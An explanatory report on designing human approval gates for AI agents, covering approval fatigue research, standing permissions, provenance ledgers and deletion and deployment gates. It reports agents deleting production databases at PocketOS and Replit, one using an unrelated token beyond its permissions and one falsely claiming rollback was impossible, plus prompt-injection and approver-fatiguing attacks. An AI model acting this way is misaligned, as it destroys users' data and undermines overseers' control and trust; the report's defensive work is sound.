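Visible failures may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive. The defects also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

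### What practitioners say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers.

| How they handle permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
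| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |

Nearly half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents say they read requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers who blocked a dangerous command. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the two groups did different things in different settings. But people often overestimate their own care, and for the same reason Salerno and colleagues think the reported share who have become less careful is probably too low. Their respondents also volunteered, so people with strong views about permissions may be over-represented.

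The interviews show that skimming can be a sensible response to the number of requests. One practitioner said that approving everything by hand defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests.

A long record of approvals is poor evidence of what someone wants. A person who has clicked "allow" two hundred times may trust the action, or they may be tired or late for a deadline. Salerno and colleagues advise developers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. This advice is especially relevant to products that learn from past decisions or offer to "always allow" an action.

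In an experiment by Yan, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance. The rules blocked fewer of the actions that went too far than either alternative, even though people wrote them before fatigue could set in. Most participants' rules told the agent to ask, so the same people had to decide later in the day, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

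### What a card should show first

None of these studies compared how human approvers respond to different orders of information on an approval card, so the following order is an inference from their results.

The top line should state the operation and every target in plain words, and it should be written without the agent's help. A quarter of practitioners say they focus on the command or title, so some approvers may read little else. The line should include the targets because an extra recipient or a wrong volume changes who or what the action affects, and because the 15 models could not catch an extra recipient when the text omitted it. For the mistaken deletion, the line would be "Permanently delete volume staging-2 and its snapshots".

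Anything that doesn't fit the request should appear directly below. Trusted code can often find these mismatches without a model. It can look up whether the user has written to an address before or whether a server is using a disk, and display the user's original words next to the target. A developer who sees "delete the old staging volume" above "staging-2, in use now" has a specific reason to stop.

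The card should also state whether anyone can undo the action, and how. Salerno and colleagues recommend this because practitioners already consider reversibility when they decide. The statement has to come from the executing service's settings, because a false assurance about backups would be worse than none.

The card should next show the choices the agent made on its own. In the deletion example, it interpreted "old" as the earliest creation date. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies valued lists of such assumptions, and some used them to find errors. Only the agent can explain its interpretation, so the card should label this part as the agent's account. Trusted code can add the other volumes that the same words could have meant.

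The remaining arguments can go underneath, complete but less prominent, followed by the agent's general explanation. Nothing that affects the outcome should be missing. For an email, the approver must be able to open the full text as the recipient will see it.

A card in this order still depends on the approver having information the program lacks. If the person on duty has never heard of either staging volume, even a perfect card can't help them, and the request should go to someone who has.

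### How many requests a person can judge

No study here gives a safe number of approval requests per day. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in the session, so the result after 50 requests does not show that a lower number would be safe. Approvers need to be asked less often, but that alone is not enough.

The time each decision takes roughly limits how many a person can make in a day. Anthropic writes that developers can face dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day. If a proper decision takes one minute, 200 requests take more than three hours, and hardly anyone will spend that long. Kodathala and colleagues found an average of 0.75 requests per task with AgentDojo. At that rate, a developer who delegates 20 such tasks a day would see about 15 requests and need about 15 minutes. Decisions that require investigation take longer. The programmers who fixed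 hidden defects needed almost eleven minutes per task, so a person can probably make only a few such decisions a day before other work suffers.

The proportion of requests that deserve a refusal may matter as much as the total number of requests. With each harmless request, approvers learn to expect to say yes. If the small result on visible failures holds up, even one success can make people less careful with the next task. Requiring approval only for high-impact actions keeps more of the approver's attention for requests they might realistically refuse.

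Requesting approval too rarely can also let attacks through, as Kodathala and colleagues found in a simulation. They assumed that each request in a session makes the next approval more likely. When every action required approval, 35% of attacks succeeded, compared with 62% when none did. Requiring approval only for amounts and new payees lowered the figure to 31%, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking changed when the researchers altered their assumptions about fatigue, so the numbers shouldn't guide a real policy. They do show that removing requests helps only if the actions no longer needing approval are harmless or covered by another control.

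Limiting repeated requests also helps, but only partly. In another simulation, an agent that kept asking always got approval eventually when there was no limit. With limits, it still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, because each request was another chance for an imperfect approver to say yes.

Merging requests can reduce the number of approvals without leaving actions unchecked. If an agent wants to delete 40 temporary files, one card that lists all 40 is easier to judge than 40 separate cards, provided the approval covers exactly those files. But merging shouldn't postpone every decision to the end. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps, because an early mistake can otherwise spoil every later step.

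A team can measure its own limit by occasionally showing approvers a test request with a plausible but wrong target, without executing anything, whatever they answer, and counting how many they refuse. Anthropic's method of changing only the displayed text would work for this. Approvers should know about the tests. If people catch most of the test requests in the morning and few in the afternoon, the gate is sending requests too often. If they miss them at all hours, the team should first check whether the card shows the fact that would have revealed the mistake.

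## Permissions that cover more than one action

A standing permission, such as "always allow", is an approval that also covers later actions. It reduces the number of requests approvers get, but they give it before the agent has chosen exactly what those actions will be.

### Five scopes of approval

An approval can cover one action, a class of commands, a session, a plan, or everything that happens inside a sandbox. Most of the examples in the table come from Claude Code.

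| Scope | Fixed | Left free | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Operation, target and parameters, if the approval is bound | Nothing that affects the outcome | After one execution, or at expiry |
| Class of commands, such as `npm test *` | The words before the asterisk, and the project | Everything after those words | When the user deletes the rule |
| Session, such as "allow file edits" | The type of action | Which files, and what changes | When the session ends |
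| Plan | The text the user read, and how the program treats later actions | The individual calls | When the user changes the mode or starts a new session |
| Sandbox | The folders and network addresses within reach | Every command that stays inside | When the user changes the limits |

When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any text. Anthropic explains that the program saves the answer as a rule for all future sessions in the same repository. The words before the asterisk determine how much the rule covers. `git log *` allows only commands that list past changes, while `git *` allows every git command, including those that delete work.

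Some rules allow more than they appear to. Devbox runs other commands in a prepared environment, so a rule for `devbox run *` also covers a deletion such as `devbox run rm -rf .`. Claude Code has some protection against this. It offers a standing approval only when the request can show everything that approval would allow, and a general rule for the search command `find` doesn't cover searches that delete what they find.

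A plan describes what the agent intends to do, usually without listing each call. In Claude Code, approving a plan also sets the mode for the rest of the work. The user can choose automatic mode, which Anthropic warns "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. Users reject plans far more often than single actions, so plan approval may work well for catching a wrong approach. But a plan to "remove the unused volumes" leaves the agent to decide which volumes are unused.

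A sandbox limits what the agent's commands can reach, so they can run without asking the user. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (20 October 2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. The sandbox lets commands change files only in the working folder and contact only approved servers. If a command tries to exceed these limits, the user gets a permission request. The limits also apply to any program the command starts, so they hold even when nobody can tell from the command what it will do.

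The 84% figure is a reduction in interruptions. Anthropic describes the reduction as safe, but the article doesn't count harmful actions with and without the sandbox. Developers at other companies may also do different work, so their reduction could differ. A sandbox permits everything inside its limits, including deleting the project's files. Anthropic's documentation notes that any setup with outgoing network access can still leak data the agent can read, and that the shell-command sandbox doesn't contain Claude Code's built-in file tools or MCP servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures along permitted outgoing routes.

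### Arguments for and against standing permissions

The main argument for standing permissions is that people read requests more carefully when there are fewer of them. If an agent runs the same tests fifty times a day, the fiftieth request gives the developer no new information, and answering it adds to approval fatigue.

Standing permissions also let work continue while nobody is available. Without them, an agent working overnight may stop at its first approval request and wait until morning. When no user is present, recent versions of Claude Code deny any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it, so unattended work depends on permissions someone set up beforehand.

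The main argument against permissions that cover more than one action is that the approver hasn't seen the later targets or parameters. A developer who allows one command and clicks "don't ask again" has judged that command, but the permission also covers commands the agent hasn't written yet. The request on the screen is often one of the most harmless the permission covers, so the developer should ask whether they would accept the worst one.

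This objection is more serious when the approver would have checked each later action carefully. A tired approver might miss a wrong recipient that a simple comparison in code would always catch. If code can check everything that matters about an action, a narrow standing permission could well be safer than a hundred separate requests. But if the decision depends on something only the person knows, the standing permission removes the only useful check.

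Standing permissions also tend to accumulate, which Wang and colleagues call scope creep. Each "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and none of the 21 production agents they examined had a principled way to narrow it again. Users can often remove permissions by hand, but they have to remember that the permissions exist. Claude Code lists its saved rules, and if a user deletes one, the change applies from the agent's next tool call.

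Users can't always revoke a permission they have given. Michael and Roesner found that users of Claude Cowork could not revoke a folder permission within the app. Of the 21 research systems and proposals they reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, and two of those six allowed it only between sessions. Another two turned a user's one-time decisions into lasting policy and gave the user no way to reverse this.

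### "Always allow deletion in this folder"

Suppose a developer gives this permission for a folder called `build`, which contains files that a program generates from the source code. If any are lost, the program can regenerate them in a few minutes. The permission saves many requests and seems reasonable.

A month later, a colleague saves the only copy of some test results in `build`, and the agent deletes them when it clears the folder as usual. The agent followed the permission as written, which specified the files by location. But the developer had meant to allow the deletion of files that were easy to replace, and until then that described everything in `build`.

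Claude Code's mode for accepting edits is a broad version of this permission, since it lets ordinary removal commands run anywhere in the working folder. The program checks that each path really leads inside the folder, but this check does not show whether a file matters.

Permission to delete files is much safer if it covers only files the agent created, or if "delete" means moving files somewhere the user can restore them from. Limiting the permission to a dedicated folder that nobody else can write to also works. Without any of these limits, permanent deletions in a shared project folder need review.

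### "Send replies to this customer"

This permission fixes the recipient, so it prevents an email to a stranger as long as the program checks every address. For example, if a customer has copied a supplier into the conversation, a reply to everyone would also go to the supplier.

When a permission to send email fixes only the recipient, the agent still chooses the text and attachments, which can cause most of the harm. It could promise a refund that the company doesn't offer or attach another customer's contract, and the approver wouldn't have read the message. When a permission covers deleting files in a folder, the approver mainly needs to know which files the agent has chosen.

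Code can enforce some useful limits, such as no attachments and no more than three replies a day. It can also restrict the agent to a fixed message with a few blanks, such as an order number and a delivery date, which the code fills in from the order system. A permission for messages like these is easy to defend because the approver has read nearly every word in advance. If the customer is complaining or negotiating a price, someone should approve each reply.

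### Bounded grants

A bounded grant is a standing permission that states what must stay the same and how far everything else may vary. In the system built by Kodathala and colleagues, an approver can tick "allow similar" on the approval card. The gateway, not the agent, then writes the grant and its limits based on the action on the card, and the approver's signature covers those limits.

Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses stay fixed. Only amounts and free text can vary, up to a maximum amount and a maximum length. Each grant works for only one tool in one session, and has an expiry time and limits on the number of uses and the total amount.

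For example, an approver might accept a €40 refund to a customer and allow similar ones. The grant could permit up to five refunds to the same account until 18:00, with none above €40 and no more than €120 in total. It would not cover a refund to another account, even for €1.

The formal proofs cover the limits on amount and number of uses, but not free text such as the customer replies. A 500-character limit prevents a long reply but still allows "we will refund the full price", which is only 29 characters.

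Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that tried to use a permission for one recipient to reach another. They compared a system that offered "allow similar" with one that displayed the same trusted card but didn't offer that option.

| Simulated approver | Failure rate without grants | Failure rate with grants |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly attentive, but sometimes overlooks a difference | 0.20 | 0.00 |
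| Careless, approves 30% of requests without reading | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Without grants, the message to the new recipient arrived as an ordinary request, and the attentive approver overlooked the changed address in a fifth of the trials. With grants, the gateway compared the recipient with the approved one, so the approver didn't have to notice the change. The careless approver did worse with grants because approving a grant without reading it also approved its later uses.

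Each figure comes from 20 trials, and the researchers chose the approvers' error rates themselves, so the numbers don't predict what people would do. But the opposite results have a more general explanation, which is that a grant applies one decision, good or bad, to several actions. A product could reduce the danger by keeping "allow similar" away from the ordinary approve button, so that creating a grant takes a deliberate step.

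The experiments don't show how many approval requests bounded grants save. Grants made no difference in the comparison of approval policies because none of the AgentDojo tasks repeated a similar action.

A limit on a total also requires a running count. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a user set a budget for purchases that an agent makes later. Kodathala and colleagues found that the budget limits total spending only if the developer's own software stores and adds up earlier payments. Otherwise, two payments that are each below the budget both pass, even if together they exceed it.

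Their gateway also counts actions and payments across separate permissions. By default, it requires a fresh approval after five actions that change something, or $200 in payments, within ten minutes, and no grant can replace that approval. In their simulation, splitting a large payment into small ones always succeeded without this rule and never with it.

### When every step is permitted

A running total can limit spending because amounts of money add up. Other actions can combine into something the user would never have allowed, even when each one is small and within its limits.

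Suppose an agent has permission to write files to a folder called `Reports`. On Monday it exports a customer list there, which the permission covers. On Tuesday the user asks it to share `Reports` with an outside contractor. The approval card correctly names the folder and the contractor, and the user agrees because they have forgotten about the export or never knew about it. The contractor can now read the customer list.

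Exact binding doesn't help, because both actions ran as approved. The order can also be reversed. If the user shares an empty folder on Monday and the agent exports the list to it on Tuesday, the disclosure happens through an ordinary file write that needs no approval.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call this a cumulative authorization failure. In their main example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and recipient are permitted and the file name looks normal, so the approver can recognise the violation only by connecting the attachment with the earlier copying and the original restriction.

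### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that makes this connection for the approver. A trusted program records the agent's actual tool calls and their effects, and ignores the agent's description of them. It also keeps a graph of where files came from, with links for "derived from", "copied to" and "granted access to".

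Whenever the agent writes a new file, the file inherits the history of everything that went into it. If `L(z)` is the set of sources behind a file `z`, and the agent makes `z'` from the inputs `z₁` to `zₖ`, the rule is:

`L(z') ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)`

The new file's history therefore includes the histories of all its inputs. This rule is deliberately cautious. A file of totals counts as derived from the raw invoices even if it contains none of their individual rows, so the program also has to check how the agent transformed the data.

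Before an important action, the program works out the combined effect and compares it with the user's restriction. The result is "allowed", "violation" or, if part of the history is missing, "unknown". In the `Reports` example, the graph would link the customer database to the exported file, the file to the folder and the folder to the contractor.

The approver doesn't see this result. The screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact pending action next to the file's history. Just above the buttons, a short statement connects the history to the action: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and the agent is about to send it to the auditor. The approver can open the recorded events behind the statement, but must decide for themselves whether the action breaks the restriction.

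Hossain and colleagues tested the display with 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four versions. Each person judged six harmful and six harmless requests, for 960 decisions in total.

| What participants saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 23.4 seconds |
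| The arguments, the restriction and a log in time order | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 38.6 seconds |
| The ledger, with the same facts as the log | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The ledger reorganised the facts in the log, and participants who used it approved 24.2% of the harmful requests, compared with 32.5% for those who used the log. After adjustment for differences such as the type of task, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger may therefore have had no effect on these decisions, though it seemed to save a few seconds.

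It also did not help with some of the cases it was meant for. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either display. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a link. Half the requests in the study were harmful, which probably made participants more suspicious than an approver who rarely sees a harmful one.

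The results were stronger when the recording program blocked actions without human review. The researchers ran two small language models on tasks that contained misleading instructions. Without blocking, one model carried out forbidden actions in 52 of 120 runs and the other in 58. When the program blocked both violations and unknown cases, those counts fell to 6 and 7, but each model completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120.

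In a separate test with 120 forbidden actions, the program identified 107, missed 7 and marked 6 as unknown. It identified 38 of the 40 that could be recognized from the action alone, and 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps. The actions were scripted variations on 24 situations, so they are less varied than actions from 120 separate situations would be.

Without the links between files, the program found 48 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, and without any memory of earlier events it found 16. Without the user's restriction it found 30, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases. A user who never says that customer data must stay inside the company therefore gets much less protection.

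Gaps in the record are probably the biggest practical problem. When the researchers withheld some of the events, the program found only 51 of the 80 violations, and blocking every unknown case reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. Such gaps are likely in ordinary offices. If a colleague shares `Reports` through the storage service's website, the agent's tool calls don't record the change. To detect it, the program would have to read the folder's current sharing settings before each export.

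## Approval gates for deletion and deployment

A request to delete data or deploy software can be very short and rarely shows how much it will affect. The gate therefore has to look up most of what the approver needs to know, such as which environment an identifier belongs to and what depends on it. Agents deleted production databases at Replit in 2025 and at PocketOS in 2026. Neither deletion had to pass such a gate, though a gate would have solved only part of the problem.

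### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Cursor, an AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's database, which was on a volume at Railway, a cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, before he knew whether Railway could recover anything.

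Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume. This required an API token, a secret text that lets a program act for an account, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, which contained the volume's identifier but nothing about its environment.

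Railway replied with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a blog post by Abdelwahab, one of its engineers. The two accounts agree on the central facts but differ on some details.

| Point | PocketOS's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Nobody asked the agent to delete anything | The same |
| Token | Every Railway token has full powers | Narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account |
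| Confirmation | None | The API deleted at once, while the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo |
| Backups | Stored on the same volume, so they disappeared with it | The request also deleted the backups' records, so they looked unavailable, but Railway keeps other copies off-site |
| Recovery | No answer after 30 hours | All data recovered |

The last row differs because Crane wrote first. About two days after the deletion, he posted that the data was back. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway's chief executive confirmed this. Both men said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact, so most of the wait came before they connected. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

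The loss of three months of bookings, which many people still associate with this case, was therefore temporary, but recovering the data did not undo the disruption. By Crane's account, customers arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. He spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane quotes a real warning about the backups. Railway listed "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" among the known limits of its backup feature. Its database guide still contained the warning in August 2026, along with a note that these backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume.

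When Crane asked the agent for its reasons, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That answer is weak evidence of what caused the action, because a model's explanation after the event is new text written in reply to a question. Crane complains that Railway didn't ask for confirmation, but he doesn't say how he had set Cursor's own command approvals or whether Cursor showed anyone the command before it ran.

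### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform builds and hosts apps. Fortune (2025), citing his posts, reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent not to proceed without his approval.

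In most engineering teams, a freeze is a setting that blocks deployments until somebody lifts it. Lemkin's freeze seems to have existed only in the conversation. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry describes it as repeated instructions not to make changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by promising a planning-only mode, which suggests that users had no setting that would have enforced a freeze.

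Masad also confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database. Most of the other details come from Lemkin's posts and from what the agent told him. The agent wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible. LatestLY reproduces Lemkin's later post that the rollback had worked, and The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback feature that includes database changes.

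In both incidents, users received false information about recovery. At Replit it came from the agent, and at PocketOS the dashboard made existing backups look unavailable. An approval card should describe an action as recoverable only if a restore has been tested.

### What approval could have changed

| | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| What a bound approval would have changed | Railway would have held the request until a person approved deleting that production volume | The platform would have held the deletion until Lemkin approved it |
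| What needed narrower credentials | A token made for web domains could delete volumes across the whole account | An agent doing development work could write to the production database |

At PocketOS, the approval gate would have had to be at Railway. A gate in Cursor could have shown the developer the command, but the command contained only an identifier beginning `3d2c42fb`, and a person who believed the agent was cleaning up staging might well have approved it. Railway's systems had the information that the volume belonged to production. A gate there would also have covered every route to the deletion, including the API, which the agent used to bypass the safer route in Railway's dashboard.

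Narrower credentials would have stopped the agent without anyone having to notice a problem, but it matters how they are narrowed. Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace, and a project or one of its environments, all of which limit where a token works. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to the production environment could still have deleted the production volume. PocketOS needed a token limited to one kind of operation, and of the four types of access Abdelwahab describes, only the one for outside apps has permissions that detailed.

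Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit now gives developers a separate development database by default, where they can test changes to the data's structure. This separation would have prevented Lemkin's loss more reliably than an approval step, because the agent would have had no means of deleting the production data even if an approver had mistakenly allowed it. But someone eventually has to change the production database too, and separation doesn't help with that change.

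Railway now delays API deletions by 48 hours and also delays deleting the backups. It directs agents to a server that gives them short-lived access to chosen projects and a fixed set of tools. An agent with a permitted deletion tool can still choose the wrong volume, so Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. Railway's Guardrails feature lets administrators switch off certain actions for other members. At the time of the post, its only two policies covered exposing services to the public internet, not deletion.

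### A gate for deletion, step by step

The following sequence assumes that trusted code does each step and that the agent only proposes the deletion.

1. Resolve every name to a permanent identifier. "The old staging volume" becomes one volume in one account. If the words fit two volumes, the program asks which one the user means before it prepares any approval.
2. Look up the environment, the number of objects, the dependants and the backups. Dependants are whatever stops working or disappears along with the target, such as a service that uses the disk. For backups, the program needs the date of the newest one and whether it will survive this deletion.
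3. Produce a preview by running the selection without deleting anything. The result is a list of objects, each with its identifier and current version.
4. Ask a person to approve that list. The effect descriptor contains the list or its digest, along with the type of deletion and the length of any delay.
5. Recheck the approval and every listed object when the deletion runs. This is commit-time authorization applied to a list.
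6. Delete recoverably. The service hides or detaches the objects now and destroys them only after a delay, and anyone responsible for the data can cancel in the meantime.

The second step would probably have mattered most at PocketOS, because a request labeled "Production volume, in use, backups deleted with it" is hard to approve by accident during a staging task.

The sixth step needs care because a delay may cover only one of several ways to lose the same data. In *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a Railway customer asked for help in May 2026 after replacing a database volume. He was told that a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period, but that he could not recover the data if he had wiped the volume instead. In another support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted the tables inside a database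 asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The customer was told that these were "two very different scenarios". A team should list each operation that can destroy its data (deleting the volume, wiping it, dropping tables, deleting rows) and find out which it can undo.

The agent must not be able to shorten the delay or trigger the final destruction. The system must also notify someone of the pending deletion, preferably the data's owner as well as the approver, who has already decided to allow it. A two-day delay is short if the deletion runs on a Friday evening and nobody opens the affected service until Monday.

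Recoverable deletion replaces a search for off-site copies with a restoration that takes minutes, but it doesn't suit everything. A company that has to erase a person's data by a legal deadline must count the delay before permanent deletion toward that deadline, and a leaked password should stop working immediately. Recoverable deletion also can't prevent an outage if a service is still using the disk.

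### Forty records that become four thousand

Suppose a manager asks an agent to remove closed customer accounts. The agent proposes to delete every record whose status is `closed`. At 10:00 the filter matches 40 records, and the manager approves. At 10:20 a faulty import from the billing system marks 3,963 paying customers as closed. Three of the original 40 customers have meanwhile reopened their accounts. The deletion runs at 10:30, when the filter matches 4,000 records.

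Neither the text of the filter nor its digest has changed. The outcome depends on what the approval recorded.

| What the approval fixes | What happens at 10:30 |
|---|---|
| The filter | The program deletes 4,000 records, 3,963 of them because of the faulty import |
| The filter and a maximum of 40 | The program refuses, because 4,000 is more than 40 |
| The 40 identifiers | The program deletes all 40, including the three reopened accounts |
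| The 40 identifiers and the version of each record | The program deletes 37 and reports the three that changed |

A maximum takes a few minutes to add and is much better than nothing, but it limits only how many records the program can delete. If the import had marked three paying customers as closed, the count would have stayed at 40 and the program would have deleted those three.

The last arrangement fits in one database command. Here the program has saved the approved identifiers and versions in a table called `approved_items`, which the agent can't write to:

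```sql
UPDATE customers AS c
SET    deleted_at = now()
FROM   approved_items AS a
WHERE  a.approval_id = 'ap-207'
  AND  c.id = a.customer_id
  AND  c.version = a.version
  AND  c.status = 'closed';
```

The command sets a deletion time on each matching record instead of erasing it, and the application hides any record that has a deletion time. A customer who was not on the approved list can't match, even if the import changed their status. The database reports that it changed 37 rows, which shows that three items need another look. The same transaction should also check that nobody has withdrawn approval `ap-207`.

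Whether deleting 37 of 40 records is acceptable depends on the data. Closed accounts are independent, so skipping three does no harm, and the card can include a notice that the program will skip any record that has changed. If the 40 records were parts of one invoice, deleting only some of them would leave the invoice incomplete, so the program should cancel the whole operation.

A gate that works from the list would delete the right records but would not detect the jump from 40 to 4,000. Rerunning the filter just before the deletion takes little work and would catch it. A hundredfold increase is a good reason to stop and tell the manager, who may then discover the faulty import.

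Deleting 40 customers can delete many more records, because databases often have a rule that deletes a customer's orders and invoices along with the customer. The preview has to follow these rules and show, for example, "40 customers, 212 orders, 198 invoices". If the deletion is recoverable, the rule takes effect only when the records are finally destroyed, perhaps a week later. By then a colleague may have attached a new complaint that the approval didn't cover to one of the accounts, so the program that destroys the records needs its own check against the approved list.

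If the manager does want to delete 4,000 accounts, nobody will read a list that long, so the card can show the total, a breakdown by something the manager understands (country, year of closure, unpaid balance), the most recently active accounts and a link to the full list. The approval still covers exactly those 4,000 identifiers, although the manager has judged them only as groups. An unexpected group, such as "3,963 accounts closed today", would be much easier to notice in the breakdown than in the full list.

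### Why a branch is a weak target for a deployment

A deployment replaces the software that a system runs. Developers usually identify the new version by naming a branch or a tag. A branch, such as `main`, is a label that points to the newest commit in a line of work, so it moves whenever someone adds a commit. If a person approves "deploy `main`" at 10:00 and a colleague merges a change to the checkout page at 10:10, a deployment at 10:15 includes a change the approver never saw.

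In Git, anyone with sufficient rights can move a tag, such as `v2.4`, to another commit, even though a tag looks more permanent. Tags can also move in registries that store container images (packages holding a program and everything it needs to run), so `shop:2.4` may refer to one image today and another tomorrow. The Claude Code plugin flaw among Santos-Grueiro's advisories was a mix-up of this type.

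A commit's hash is a better target because it fixes the source code, but two builds of the same commit can still produce different programs. The build system downloads libraries and adds a base image, and it can pick up different versions of these on different days. The strongest target is the digest of the finished artifact, the file or image that the build produced. For a container image, a reference with a digest looks like `shop@sha256:8f3c…` and can't refer to a different image.

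The team can build once, test that artifact in staging, ask for approval of its digest and then deploy the same artifact to production. If the team rebuilds after approval, even from the same commit, customers get an artifact that the team did not test.

An approver can't tell from a digest what is being deployed, so the approval card has to show the source commit, the changes since the version now running and the test results. These details must come from a record that the build system made, because a digest identifies a file, not the source code that went into it. If the agent supplies both the digest and the description, the approver again has to trust the agent's account.

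### What else a deployment approval should fix

The same artifact can have very different effects depending on how a team deploys it. An approval for a new version of a web shop might contain these fields, with invented values:

| Field | Approved value | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | `shop@sha256:8f3c…` | The program deploys a newer build |
| Environment | Production, Europe | An approval meant for staging works in production |
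| Configuration | Version 31, with its digest | The shop sends payments to the wrong account |
| Database migration | No. 187, adds a column for delivery notes | The program also runs a migration that removes data |
| Rollout share | 5% of visitors, then ask again | A fault reaches every customer at once |
| Rollback version | `shop@sha256:27be…` | Nobody knows which version to restore |
| Version now running | `shop@sha256:27be…` | The deployment silently undoes a colleague's urgent fix |

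Configuration means the settings that a program reads when it starts, such as which database and payment provider to use. The approver should see how the proposed settings differ from the current ones. The record should identify passwords only by version number, because showing them on the card would expose them.

A database migration changes the structure of stored data and is often the only part of a deployment that a team can't reverse. Replit warns in its documentation that publishing an update with database changes may need careful planning to avoid downtime or data loss, and that some changes are incompatible with the app's existing code. Its development and production databases also run on different infrastructure, with different storage limits and connection behaviour, so a migration that works in development may still fail in production.

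Migrations also affect the rollback. If migration 187 only adds a column, the earlier version of the shop can ignore it and still run. If it removes a column that the earlier version reads, restoring that version won't work, and the rollback field on the card is wrong. A common remedy is to split the work into two deployments. The first adds the new column and starts using it, and the second removes the old column weeks later, when nobody needs to roll back. The second deployment destroys data, so it should also go through the deletion gate.

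The approved rollout share can be an exact value or an exact limit. An approver might accept a release to 5% of visitors and want to be asked again before any increase, or accept an automatic increase to 100% if the failure rate stays below 1% of requests for half an hour. The second option avoids another interruption, but it makes the threshold and the waiting time parameters too, and the agent must not be able to edit them or the failure measurements.

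Approval of a deployment assumes that a particular version is running. If a colleague deploys an urgent security fix after the approval but before the approved deployment, the approved artifact won't contain the fix. Deploying it would remove the fix from production, even though every other field in the approval is still correct. A single lookup can check whether the running version is still the expected one.

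### Saved plans

Infrastructure tools already provide a way to approve exact changes. Terraform, a widely used example, reads files that describe the servers, disks and networks a team wants and compares them with what exists. It then produces a plan that lists every resource it will create, change, destroy or replace. Replacing a resource means destroying it and creating a new one, which is harmless for many servers but can erase a database, so a reviewer should look for replacements first.

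By default the command `terraform apply` calculates a plan, displays it and waits for a person to type "yes". A team can also save the plan to a file, review it and later apply that file:

```
terraform plan -out=release.tfplan
terraform apply release.tfplan
```

The second command carries out the saved plan without prompting for confirmation, because Terraform treats passing it a saved plan as the approval. Edits made to the description files after the plan was saved don't affect this run.

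Terraform also rejects a saved plan that is out of date. It keeps a record of the resources it manages, called the state, which has a serial number that goes up with each change. A saved plan includes the state it started from. If another run has changed the state since then, Terraform refuses to apply the plan and gives an error that it is stale. The team then has to make and review a new plan.

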